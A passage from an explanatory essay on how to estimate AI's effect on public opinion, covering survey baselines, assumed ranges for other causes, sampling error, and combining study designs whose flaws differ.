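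Without the researcher's assumption, the 25.5% in the second survey could have been any figure from 0% to 100% if the boom had not happened, so the shift could lie anywhere from −74.5 to +25.5 points. The assumption narrows this range from 100 points to 8.

Chance differences between the samples widen the range again. For simple random samples of this size, the margin of error on the change is about 3 points, which would stretch the range to roughly −0.5 to 13.5. The real margin may differ, since Baumann and colleagues averaged over seven decisions and weighted the answers. On these assumptions, the data strongly suggest a positive shift but don't quite establish one.

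The range is only as reliable as the −3 and +5 used to calculate it. A researcher can support those figures by checking how far answers to similar questions moved over other 17-month periods, or how far answers on topics that AI is unlikely to affect moved over the same period. Baumann and colleagues had only one survey from before ChatGPT, so their data can't show how much these answers normally fluctuate. A researcher can also report the break-even point, which is how much other causes must have changed the figure if the AI boom had no effect. Ignoring sampling error, that is a rise of 7.5 points, and anyone who thinks the AI boom had no effect can be asked what caused it.

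### Combining evidence with different flaws

Felton concludes that no single study design will settle how social media affects teenagers, and that researchers will learn most by combining imperfect ones. In trials that randomize whole groups, some people drop out and others ignore their assignment. Studies of school phone bans or national age limits rely on strong assumptions, which are most believable over short periods. Interviews and long-term observation can show how a technology changes a group's habits but not by how much. He cites research on smoking and lung cancer as a case in which combining evidence this way worked.

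The studies need to have different flaws. Felton warns that combining studies with the same weakness does not remove it. Ten more two-arm chatbot trials would all miss the baseline shift, just as the first did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that if studies that rest on different assumptions reach similar results, one failed assumption is less likely to have produced them all.

For the customer-service law, suppose a survey found 42% support in 2022 and 52% today, and researchers judge that other causes moved support by between −4 and +3 points. The baseline shift is then 7 to 14 points. The regional comparison gives 4 points, which researchers can attribute to AI more confidently if the regions are otherwise similar, but it misses influence through national news. Subtracting those 4 points leaves 3 to 10 points that could have come from national sources.

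Researchers could then look directly for evidence of that route by interviewing journalists and experts about how AI has changed their work, or by comparing coverage of the law before and after newsrooms adopted AI. If coverage had barely changed, a national effect of 10 points would be hard to believe, and they would have to reconsider the assumed range for other causes.

Felton also suggests that if the scale of a technology's use matters, studies of whole groups should find larger effects per person than comparable studies of individuals. A town trial of AI that found no spillover would be a reason to expect less person-to-person influence, but it would not provide evidence about influence through national news.

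Even if all the studies agree, it is still difficult to determine how much of a past change AI caused. That question is different from what AI will do to someone who starts using it, and Felton knows of no work that formalizes it for trends across a population. He thinks researchers can best answer it informally for now, by trying to rule out other explanations.

### No earlier opinion was free of influence

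A sceptic might object that these studies measure change from a baseline that deserves no special respect. Outside influences had already shaped people's views of AI by early 2022. Baumann and colleagues told their respondents not to think of Skynet from the *Terminator* films or of HAL 9000, presumably because they expected that many otherwise would. Advertising for voice assistants, newspaper articles and the companies that built AI had also been shaping opinion for years. On this view, the 18% who wanted only humans to decide held views no more authentic than those of the later 25.5%.

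The measurement is still useful even though the objection is correct about the baseline, because researchers can detect a shift without judging it. The Swiss surveys can show that answers moved by 7.5 points whether or not the first set was better.

The size of the shift in the public's answers can't by itself show whether a developer should act on the current answers or correct for AI's influence. People who learn from chatbots' mistakes and people whom chatbots nudge towards their maker's interests could shift by the same amount, so judging the shift takes other evidence.

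The sceptic is right that the choice of baseline affects the size of the result. A shift measured from 2022 includes any effects of people's first encounters with ChatGPT, while one measured from 2024 leaves out the effects those encounters had already had. Both figures can be right because they cover different periods.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues would spend less effort on measuring a technology's total effect, because knowing it often doesn't tell anyone what to change. They prefer to test realistic changes to particular features, for which the alternative is clear. For example, a developer could test how public opinion would differ if its chatbot presented both sides of a disputed question by default. It would still have to try the change on whole communities, since a test on scattered individuals would miss what people pass on to one another.
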